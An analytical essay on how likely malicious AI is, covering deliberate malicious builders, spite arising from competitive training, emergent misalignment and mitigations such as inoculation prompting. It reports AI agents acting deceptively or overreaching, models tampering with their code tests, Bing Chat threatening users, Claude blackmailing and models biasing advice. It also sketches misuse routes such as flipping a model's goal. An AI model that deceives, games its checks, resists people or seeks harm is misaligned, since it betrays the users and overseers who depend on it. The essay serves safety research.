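Somebody would normally have to want to make a model malicious, however little training it takes. In *How Much Rent*, Nornagest thought hardly any developer would want to, because the AI research community is "not made up of Bond villains". Billswift had similarly argued that malicious people usually act out of sadism, revenge or the like, and couldn't see anyone programming such motives into an AI.

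### Attempts and successes

A simple formula makes Nornagest's point more exact. The expected number of AIs of a given kind is

*E* = *np* + *u*,

where *n* is the number of deliberate attempts to make one, *p* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and *u* is the expected number that arise without anyone intending them. Premise 5, that malicious AI is technically simpler, is about *p*. Premise 7, that almost no team would choose to make one, is about *n*.

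In an invented example, a thousand teams try to make a friendly AI, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and one team tries to make a malicious AI, with a 50 per cent chance. The expected number of friendly AIs is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the expected number of malicious ones is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The malicious attempt is fifty times as likely to succeed as any one friendly attempt, yet the expected number of friendly AIs is twenty times as high. It would take twenty malicious attempts to make the expected numbers equal.

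The example shows why simplicity alone doesn't make malicious AI likely. But it still gives an even chance that a malicious AI will exist, since a single attempt produces an expected number of 0.5. Ten friendly AIs elsewhere would help only if they could stop it. Nornagest's conclusion holds only if the expected number of malicious attempts is far below one. If there is one chance in a thousand that anybody will ever try, the expected number of malicious AIs falls to 0.0005.

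Expected numbers can also mislead if the attempts are alike. A thousand teams that all rely on the same method may succeed or fail together. The expected number of friendly AIs would then still be ten, but there would be a 99 per cent chance of having none.

Billswift originally compared malicious AIs with "automatically Friendly" ones, which belong to *u* because nobody sets out to make them friendly. Dlthomas pointed out that an AI somebody has tried to make malicious is more likely to be malicious than an AI built with no thought of friendliness is to be friendly. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody has tried to make a malicious AI.

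### Why few people would try

A company that sells AI needs customers, and customers pay for a system that does what they ask. A system designed to make them suffer would do that job badly, or do it well only until it had a chance to hurt someone. An AI designed to make everyone suffer would also torment its makers unless they wrote in exceptions for themselves. Like the murderer with the Outcome Pump, they would need many exceptions.

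In 2011, Nornagest considered one strategic motive, mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Nornagest thought a malicious AI would be useless as a deterrent because too few people recognised the threat. Governments now discuss the dangers of AI openly, so this objection is weaker than it was.

Deterrence is one of the few purposes for which malice might be an advantage. A country that has already been destroyed gains nothing by retaliating, so an enemy may doubt that its surviving machines would retaliate. An AI that wanted revenge for its own sake would remove that doubt. A machine that followed a rule to retaliate would also remove it, without the risk that the machine would seek revenge for other things.

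Nornagest found "situational malice" more plausible, such as in military systems, but counted it as a special case of ordinary unfriendliness. That classification fits the narrow definition of malice. An army wants its weapons to kill enemy soldiers to win the war, and to stop when the war is over. A weapon that kept trying to hurt the defeated side would be defective.

### Eleven kinds of maker

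Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, take the opposite view of how many people might try. They list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might deliberately create a malevolent AI, and say the list is very far from complete. However, they describe an unfriendly AI as one that would have a negative effect on humanity, and add that it need only be neutral to human needs. Many of the makers on their list would not need malice in wedrifid's sense, the desire to harm another.

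Six of the eleven groups want power, money or protection from the law. Armies and governments want dominance, corporations want a monopoly, black-hat hackers want to steal information or wreck infrastructure, and criminals want a machine to take the risk and blame for them. Even the "villains", who come closest to Nornagest's Bond villains, want to use AI as a tool to take over the world. An obedient AI would suit all six better than a malicious one, which might have its own plans.

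Others want a catastrophe but don't need a malicious AI to cause it. A doomsday cult that hopes to end the world by any means could use a paperclip maximiser, as could someone who wanted to die and didn't care who else did, or a psychopath who wanted to be remembered in history. The list also includes people who deny that AI is risky, because they might ignore precautions, though any malice that resulted would be unintended.

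That leaves AI safety researchers, who, if unethical, might build a problematic system to justify their funding. Safety researchers have made badly behaved models on purpose, such as the ones Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, but only to study them. These cases contradict a literal reading of the claim that no team would choose to instil bad values. But the researchers did not want anyone to get hurt, and the models did not consistently aim to harm, so the models are neither tools of a malicious user nor malicious AIs in the strict sense.

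Such research does make deliberate attempts easier, since a paper that explains how a model goes wrong can help someone cause that failure on purpose. Pistono and Yampolskiy compare their work to cybersecurity, where researchers publish exploits so that others can fix the vulnerabilities, but they left out any design details that would help a malicious actor and were neither obvious nor quick to fix. They also say that doing the opposite of the usual safety advice would often be enough to produce a dangerous system.

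None of the eleven on the list clearly needs an AI that wants harm for its own sake. So the list is better evidence that many people might build or use a dangerous AI than that many would try to build a malicious one.

### Governments

The economist Bryan Caplan, replying in 2016 to a set of claims by Yudkowsky, found it plausible that AIs would have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would create un-nice AIs on purpose. He did not find this any scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AIs made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics.

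The comparison leaves out that a cruel government depends on guards, informers and clerks. Some will refuse orders, leak documents or ignore offenses. AIs that carried out every order would remove this limit. A commenter on Caplan's post thought un-nice governments were the lesser danger partly because they suppress information, which makes them less intelligent than other governments. A government with capable AI might be able to censor information and still know what was going on.

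Caplan was also calm because he doubted that AI would become very capable very quickly. He wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and AI can now drive cars and do much else.

Still, an un-nice AI built by a government would probably serve that government. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, points out that people in the West might consider an AI malevolent if the Islamic State had built it to enforce Sharia law, and that the Islamic State might say the same of a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy. Either AI could do exactly what its makers intended without wanting anyone to suffer.

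### People who want others to suffer

People who want suffering for its own sake are the most likely to want a malicious AI, and some of them have held enormous power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses people with very high levels of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It describes how Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire while a camera filmed their deaths. According to Albert Speer, one of his ministers, Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture.

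Althaus and Baumann suggest that such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, since some of their traits are associated with an obsession with power and may help them gain it. This matters for *n* because, if only a few people will control the most capable AIs, the number of malicious attempts depends on what those few are like, and they may not be typical.

A motive that is very rare in the population can still turn up among the leaders who control very capable AI. Suppose, as another invented example, that one person in 1,000 is extremely sadistic and that such people are ten times as likely as others to become leaders. About one leader in a hundred would then be extremely sadistic. If fifty leaders controlled such AI, one after another or at the same time, and their characters were independent, the chance that at least one was extremely sadistic would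 be about 39 per cent.

How much a leader's personality contributes to atrocities is uncertain. Althaus and Baumann accept that political instability and extremist ideologies may matter more. They also note that historians may look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders are linked to wider risks, such as war and corruption, and call the evidence fairly weak.

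Their work also makes Nornagest's remark about the research community hard to check. Psychologists mostly measure dark traits with interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can answer falsely. The people who are officially diagnosed tend to have committed crimes or have severe problems, while the most dangerous people have the self-control to avoid both. A malevolent AI researcher with that self-control would look much like any other researcher. This isn't evidence that such researchers exist, but a good reputation doesn't rule them out.

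Some people want others to suffer because of their beliefs rather than a sadistic temperament. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a LessWrong post, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including violence. By its count, such fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics may think it morally good for wicked people to suffer. Retributive sadists of this kind would have no interest in puppets that cannot feel pain.

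The post reports a survey that asked 1,084 people in several countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. It counted those who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. The share who met all three conditions was 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

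Billswift could not see why anyone would program revenge into an AI, but a sizeable minority of the Americans, Britons and Pakistanis surveyed apparently approves of something much worse, creating a hell. Approving of it in a survey takes no effort, though. If the staff of an AI company with 1,000 employees answered the same way, more than a hundred of them would favour creating a hell, yet they evidently work on other things. The survey is good evidence that the motive exists, but we can't infer much from it about how often anyone would act on it.

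A reader of the post objected that atrocities don't require ideology. The reader argued that the Mongols just wanted an empire, and that they and the Western colonisers did so much harm because they were far stronger than their victims. The reader therefore wanted to spread power more evenly, whatever its holders believed. The reply was that a pure conqueror would have no intrinsic reason to inflict extreme, eternal suffering on anyone. This seems right for malicious AI, since a conqueror wants land and obedience and would order his machines to secure those. But the reader's point about power still applies to fanatics who do want such suffering, because they may never get the chance to inflict it if their enemies can fight back.

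### Malicious users and malicious AIs

A dictator who wanted to torture his enemies would only need an AI that obeyed him, not one that wanted to torture them. If he changed his mind and ordered the prisoners released, an obedient AI would release them, while a malicious one would look for a way to keep hurting them.

The obedient AI is also safer for him, because a malicious one might harm him too. He might not have to build the obedient AI himself, since developers all over the world are trying to make AIs that reliably do what their operators intend, a goal researchers call intent alignment. He could buy one of these AIs, steal it or seize the company that made it. He would have to get past any safeguards, but well-meaning developers would already have done most of the technical work.

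The formula is therefore misleading if we apply it only to AIs that are themselves malicious. For malicious use, the relevant attempts include every project that aims to build an obedient AI, and each success creates another tool that people could misuse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia" and similarly concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse an intent-aligned AI rather than from an AI with the wrong goals.

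Premise 5 also matters less if cruel people mostly want obedient machines. They need an AI that understands their orders, so it makes little difference to them whether a malicious AI is easier to specify than a friendly one. The AI might need the concept of suffering to carry out their orders well, but only the user has to want suffering.

An obedient AI would not be enough for one purpose, which is to make punishment continue without the person who ordered it. Fanatics often want their values to last forever, but a dictator who gives orders will die, lose interest or be overthrown. To keep the punishment going, he would have to build an AI that continued it without him and resisted anyone who tried to stop it. He might do this by making punishment the AI's own goal, which would make the AI malicious in the strict sense. Althaus and Baumann imagine another possibility, in which Hitler or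 Stalin has both aligned AI and the technology to live forever, and so could go on giving the orders himself.

### When attempts become cheap

Few people can pay to train a frontier AI from scratch, so for a long time the cost alone would have stopped almost all of the few people who might want to build a malicious one. Altering an existing model is cheaper. The experiments on emergent misalignment needed only a few thousand examples, because someone else had already paid to train the model.

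Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would like to build a tormentor. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to afford an attempt, the expected number of attempts is 0.0008. If the price falls until half of them can afford it, the number is 400. *n* has then risen by a factor of 500,000 without any change in their motives or in the difficulty of specifying malice. The number of friendly attempts would rise by much less, because well-funded developers could already afford them. Premise 7 could remain true of nearly every development team but become almost irrelevant, because the malicious attempts would come from individuals with a copy of somebody else's work.

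Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argues that publishing AI research could help careless builders. In its example, Dr. Good spends years testing an AI to make sure it is safe, while Dr. Amoral doesn't bother and would therefore win any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers will all join the careful side. But if they then publish their methods, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and finish the job without them. A malicious builder could also use the published plans.

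Pistono and Yampolskiy see risks in both open and closed AI code. Open code would let people without much technical skill convert a safe AI into a malevolent one. Closed code would let a group work unobserved. In favor of openness, they also note that historically more people have wanted to fix software than to do damage with it. They say it is unclear how to solve this problem.

An attacker might not need a copy. Yampolskiy mentions that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage a system during development, and hackers could alter one after its release, for instance by flipping the sign of its goal. He also expects AI software that lets users "just add goals", so anyone could supply a bad one. He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind, because its designer can include every other kind of fault, and thinks little could be done about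 it once AI is widespread.

That last claim is probably too pessimistic. Falling costs help much more with making a model malicious than with getting it to do harm on a large scale. Someone with a laptop might make a small model as vicious as they liked, but it would have to get past the defences of banks, hospitals and governments, whose own AIs would run on far more hardware. If half of the 400 attempts produced a malicious AI, and each of those had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating those defences, the expected number of disasters would be 400 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.2. Defences ten times as good would reduce it to 0.02. These figures are also invented, but they show that the outcome may depend more on the defences than on how hard malice is to specify.

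Large developers also get new capabilities first, which gives defenders some time to prepare before cheap copies appear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends controls on computing power and better information security to keep the most capable systems away from fanatics and malevolent people. Yampolskiy mentions the more drastic possibility that an early benevolent superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a malevolent one, but thinks this is very likely to fail.

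All these defences assume that the people with the most computing power oppose malicious AI. The defences would do much less against a saboteur inside a large developer, who could use its resources without paying for them. They would do nothing against a head of state who controlled both the largest AIs and the agencies meant to guard them, and who could afford an attempt at any price.

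## How malice could arise without anyone intending it

An AI could become malicious even if every developer wanted it to be kind, or at least obedient. In the formula *E* = *np* + *u*, these cases belong to *u*, and premise 8 is that they are rare. The usual reason for accepting this is that an AI with the wrong goals would probably be indifferent to people. A goal can oppose people's welfare or wishes only if it refers to them, and most goals, such as proving theorems or increasing a company's revenue, don't.

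### Indifference as the default

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an early 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), defends a bleak version of this view in a dialogue with a fictional optimist. The "ruthless sociopath" would lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefited, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. But it would not want to hurt people, so it would be indifferent rather than malicious.

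An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, could not be choosing its actions at random. The post's author thinks that, in practice, it could find the right ones in only two ways. It could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which the author calls consequentialism, or it could imitate skilled humans.

A search for the most effective means can make harmless goals dangerous, as with the dopamine drip. An AI that has supposedly learned not to lie may have learned only not to get caught. Imitating people doesn't cause this problem by default, because most people aren't ruthless. The author attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation, but argues that superintelligence would require consequentialism, whether developers added it to language models or built something else.

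One commenter pointed out that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for its results. A model that started from imitation might become a consequentialist and still keep human-like goals, much as people pursue goals but also have social instincts. The author replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress there, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. The author thinks errors would pile up unless the models judged ideas by their results, and that centuries of doing so would dilute what they had first learned from people. The commenter thought language models could probably make such progress with some changes, but that developers would be likely to make them ruthless by accident.

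The two disagreed about whether an AI would keep caring about people, but neither suggested that it would come to hate them. If the author is right about dilution, it would presumably remove any grudges the models learned from people as well as the kindness.

Indifference could still be fatal. Another post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, observes that horses are still around, though no longer economically useful, because some people enjoy having them. An AI that didn't enjoy having people around would lack that reason to spare them. The misconduct of today's AI agents also looks more like indifference than malice. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that agents given hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached, but did so to complete the task or appear to complete it.

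However, developers train an AI and keep whatever does well, rather than picking goals at random. Some kinds of training might favour malice. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite, the intrinsic wish to frustrate what others want.

### Spite as a deterrent

A spiteful AI might do well because others are afraid to provoke it. Suppose AI A has a resource worth 4 units, which AI B can take. A can then retaliate, which makes A lose another 2 units and B lose 6. If A cares only about its own resources, it won't retaliate, because that would add to its loss. B can predict this, so it takes the resource.

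Now suppose A also values each unit that B loses at half a unit. Retaliation is then worth −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1 to A, so A would retaliate. B would gain 4 units but lose 6 to retaliation, so it leaves A alone. The spiteful version of A ends up 4 units richer than the selfish version without hurting anyone. Developers who kept whichever version finished with more resources would choose the spiteful one, and might never see it act spitefully.

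Economists study this kind of selection in indirect evolutionary game theory, where agents act on their preferences but selection depends on the material results. Here, selection favours spite only if B knows what A wants. If B can't tell a selfish A from a spiteful one and takes the resource from both, the selfish A loses 4 units and the spiteful A loses 6. Dekel and colleagues, cited by Macé and colleagues, found that selection doesn't favour preferences about others when nobody can observe those preferences. AIs that could inspect one another's code might be able to observe each other's preferences better than people can.

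Spite also makes fighting seem less harmful to an agent. If a conflict destroys 10 units on each side, an agent that gains half a unit of value from each unit the other loses counts the conflict as a net loss of only 5. Two such agents would have less reason to settle a dispute peacefully, and might fight if either misjudged what the other would accept.

### Winning by making a rival lose

Training can also reward harm directly, without any need for a reputation. Suppose two AIs finish a task with scores *a* and *b*, and the developers keep the first AI only if *a* > *b*, so only the difference, *a* − *b*, matters. Near the end of the task, the first AI has 50 points and three units of effort left, and its rival has 52 points. If each unit can either add a point to the first AI's score or take one from its rival's, the first AI can win by 53 to 52 or by 50 to 49. Both results are equally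 good under the developers' rule, although the first AI did more useful work when it raised its own score.

If each unit of effort spent on sabotage takes away two points, two units are enough to win 50 to 48, and sabotage becomes the better method. If the developers had rewarded the AI for *a* alone, it would have gained nothing from sabotage.

The pressure to sabotage rivals is weaker when there are more competitors. In a contest among eleven AIs, an AI that sabotages one rival still has nine others to beat, whereas raising its own score helps against all ten. Contests between two players are therefore the most likely to favour sabotage.

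Researchers already train language models in such contests. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes agents that play language games against each other, typically with rewards of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a single model plays both sides of zero-sum games to improve its general reasoning. A developer can therefore have good reasons for using this method that are unrelated to conflict.

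In a zero-sum game the players' rewards satisfy *R*₀ + *R*₁ = 0, so maximising *R*₀ is the same as minimising *R*₁. An agent that wants a high score for itself and an agent that wants a low score for its opponent will therefore make the same moves and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only outside such games. For example, if they were offered a deal that gave both sides 10 points, the first would accept and the second would refuse.

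It is not yet clear how often training of this sort produces the second agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing astronomical amounts of suffering. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that it has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The Center had not published the work by December 2025, and none of the five publications in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) is about this question.

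Researchers could look for spite with a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). A model and a partner each start with 100 points and decide whether to give the other 50, which are doubled for the recipient. Suppose the model gives its 50 points and is then told that the partner gave nothing. It can then give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. The game has no later round in which punishing the partner could earn the model more points, so a model that only maximized its own points would decline.

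A model that paid might not be spiteful, since it could be following a norm of fairness learned from people. A better test for general spite would offer the same choice after the partner had been generous, when there would be no wrong to punish.

### Learning spite from people

Training an AI to imitate people may make it less ruthless, but it could also make it more malicious, because people who are usually kind can be vengeful. Suppose a company trains a negotiating AI on records of human negotiators, who sometimes turn down a profitable deal because the other side insulted them. An AI that cared only about profit would accept these deals, so it would match the records less well than an AI that valued the insulting party's loss.

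Macé and colleagues quote Jackson and colleagues' review of research on revenge, which suggests that people often want more than to prevent future harm. When asked to justify revenge, people say that it deters, but when they choose a punishment, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection. The reviewers conclude that deterrence may be among the least influential of the immediate motives for revenge.

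An AI that copied people who value harming wrongdoers for its own sake could learn to value it too. Some of these people would also want the wrongdoers to suffer, so the AI could learn retributive sadism as well as spite.

People are also more willing to impose large harms on members of other groups than on people in general, and this seems to have contributed greatly to genocides and war crimes. An AI could also learn malice from human habits that aren't malicious. For example, negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain. An AI that learned from them might treat a contract that could benefit everyone as if it were zero-sum.

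An AI that imitates people can acquire these motives whatever caused them in humans. The proposed evolutionary causes are less relevant to AI. Hostility to outsiders may have evolved because groups of men competed for mates, or because people helped their relatives by harming those less closely related to them. Training would create similar pressures only if it divided AIs into groups and either made them compete for scarce resources or ranked them against each other.

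General spite is rare even among humans, so an AI that learned from them would more likely be vengeful than hostile to everyone. But that would not make the AI much safer if it came to see retraining or shutdown as a wrong that people had done to it.

Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early example of hostility that its developers presumably didn't intend. For a short time it threatened users, acted jealous of a user's wife and started arguments about the date. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* relates such episodes to "personas", collections of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. If training strengthens one trait, the others may come with it. Jealous and quarrelsome characters are familiar from human writing. But Bing Chat's threats don't show that it wanted anyone to suffer, because it may have been only playing such a character.

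### Punishments that training never corrects

An AI might also learn a reasonable form of punishment and then apply it far too widely. Suppose several AIs learn to cooperate because each will punish anyone who cheats. One AI would punish a cheater for one round, and another would punish a cheater forever, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. If the threats work, nobody cheats in training, so neither rule is used and both AIs get the same score. Developers who looked only at scores would have no reason to prefer the milder AI. After its release, the harsher one might punish a partner forever for breaking an agreement because a message got lost.

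Macé and colleagues suggest that training might even favour a desire to hurt anyone who cheats, because this may be easier to learn than working out how much punishment will prevent the next offence. Human vengeance may similarly have begun as a deterrent and then grown out of proportion. Their most extreme example is the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment, which would have been hard to predict from the evolutionary advantages of punishing cheats.

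Other mistakes in generalisation need not involve punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page reports that Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of cheating in harmless tasks, such as writing poems that exploited a flaw in how the poems were graded. After this training, one of the models, GPT-4.1, produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and responses encouraging users to poison their husbands.

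This is another case of emergent misalignment, and like the others it doesn't show a lasting aim to hurt people. But developers could easily introduce the cause here by accident, because models have also learned to cheat in real training runs, for instance by tampering with the tests for their code. Taylor and colleagues say researchers still need to confirm the result with more realistic tasks and training methods.

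### A weapon with a failed safeguard

In the LessWrong thread, dlthomas said he could easily imagine a military system becoming malicious through a bug in its safeguards, though he thought ordinary unfriendliness was more likely. Nornagest classed such malice as ordinary unfriendliness, but whether he was right depends on what the safeguard was preventing.

Suppose a drone's goal is to destroy enemy vehicles, but a fault makes it mistake buses for tanks. It may kill many people, but it is indifferent to them and would ignore the passengers if they got out and walked away. A drone that never received the order to stop could also be indifferent. If its goal was to leave the enemy unable to fight, it would have nothing more to do once the enemy gave up its weapons. Nornagest's description fits both drones.

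It fits less well if the malice was there before the safeguard failed. Suppose developers train an AI commander in simulated wars and reward it for the enemy's losses minus its own side's losses. Like the AI that sabotaged its rival, the commander might come to value the enemy's losses for their own sake. The developers add a safeguard that forbids attacks in peacetime, and the commander obeys it for years. If the safeguard then fails, the commander will look for ways to make the former enemy worse off, even if that enemy surrenders. This is spite towards a group, which is malice by wedrifid's definition.

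Armies have more reason than most developers to train AI in this way, since an enemy's loss in war is often their gain. But the losses in a war game are usually soldiers, equipment and territory. An AI commander that learned to want such losses would be extremely dangerous, but it would have no reason to keep prisoners alive to torture them. The military case therefore makes accidental spite more plausible than accidental sadism.

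### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues propose changes to the rewards and tasks used in training. Developers could select AIs by their absolute scores instead of ranking them against each other, or give an AI some reward for benefiting others. In the two-player case, adding *b* to a reward of *a* − *b* leaves *a*, so the AI no longer gains from sabotage. Developers could also replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, although some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate each other, depend on zero-sum games. If an AI learns from people, developers could filter out vengeful examples or tell the people what to demonstrate. They could also search for situations that provoke the AI into conflict, and penalise any spite they find.

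These changes help only if they affect the goals the AI ends up with. If motives from early in training become lasting goals, developers have to predict which motives a task will produce and what they will turn into. If an AI's final goals depend mainly on what training rewards, less competitive rewards should help, unless the AI has another goal and is only pretending to share the intended one. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can make a misaligned AI less spiteful, but they think the idea is worth pursuing, partly because some of the changes may require few resources.

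Other AIs could exploit an AI that has no spite. If developers removed A's spite in the earlier example, B would take its resource. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in situations from game theory, found a similar pattern with cooperation. When different models played together, the losses fell on the cooperative ones, and the better a model did with a copy of itself, the more it lost in mixed pairs. Buhler thinks some spite may be desirable if it keeps other agents from bullying an AI, and that in some contexts it would be better to reduce only sadism.

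Macé and colleagues expect this danger to be fairly small because other AIs may not know how spiteful their opponent is, or may have committed to a policy before finding out. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

A rule to retaliate could take the place of spite, as with mutually assured destruction. B gains 4 units by taking A's resource, so retaliation that makes B lose slightly more than 4 would be enough to deter it. A spiteful A values each unit B loses at half a unit, so it would keep retaliating beyond that point as long as B lost more than two units for each unit A gave up. But this difference may be hard to see from outside, and Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests to distinguish spite from justified punishment.

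### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk has gradually made malice the main subject of its experiments. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed measuring the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict. A later agenda on personas also covers AIs that want to create suffering outside any conflict, and gives more attention to sadism, spite and punitiveness. The Center's researchers write that if alignment fails, "we'd rather they be indifferent to us than actively malicious". In summer 2026, the Center announced that it would concentrate on malevolent personas. Its agenda, now called *Preventing Malevolent AI*, has 18 outputs, including the experiments by Betley and colleagues on insecure code.

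Most of the field's recent results are about how to teach a model one trait from a set of examples without teaching it another. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began each training example with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. In one simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in capitals but still in English. The researchers think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The same effect may explain why training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for the code for a class.

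Inoculation has side effects. Instructions like the one used in training can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the wanted trait may be weaker without them. The Center reports that Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) dealt with the first problem by including some examples known to be safe, paired with varied instructions that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. The safe examples were only 5 per cent of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

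Another method replaces the instruction with an "inoculation adapter", a small add-on that already has the unwanted trait. The researchers attach it to the model while the model learns its task, then remove it. In nine experiments with five model families, adapters offered a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

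If a model did become hostile to someone by accident, its users might not notice. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' values affect their answers to practical questions, and that the models often don't disclose this. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst to a user considering an investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than to one considering OpenAI. Favouring Anthropic isn't malicious, but hostility towards a person or group could bias a model's advice in the same way.

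Buhler considers it very unlikely by default that anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, but worries that even studying the possibility could make it more likely by spreading ideas that encourage it. He suggests looking for historical evidence of whether sadism became more common as it became better known, and running experiments or surveys.

The worry is more plausible for language models, because they learn from what people publish. If stories about treacherous machines helped incline Claude to blackmail, as Kutasov and colleagues think, vivid stories about sadistic machines might also do harm. Some remedies avoid this problem. For example, a developer can stop ranking AIs against each other without describing malice. Inoculation adapters are riskier, because researchers must first train a component to have the trait they want to prevent, and somebody could attach it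 to a model and leave it there.
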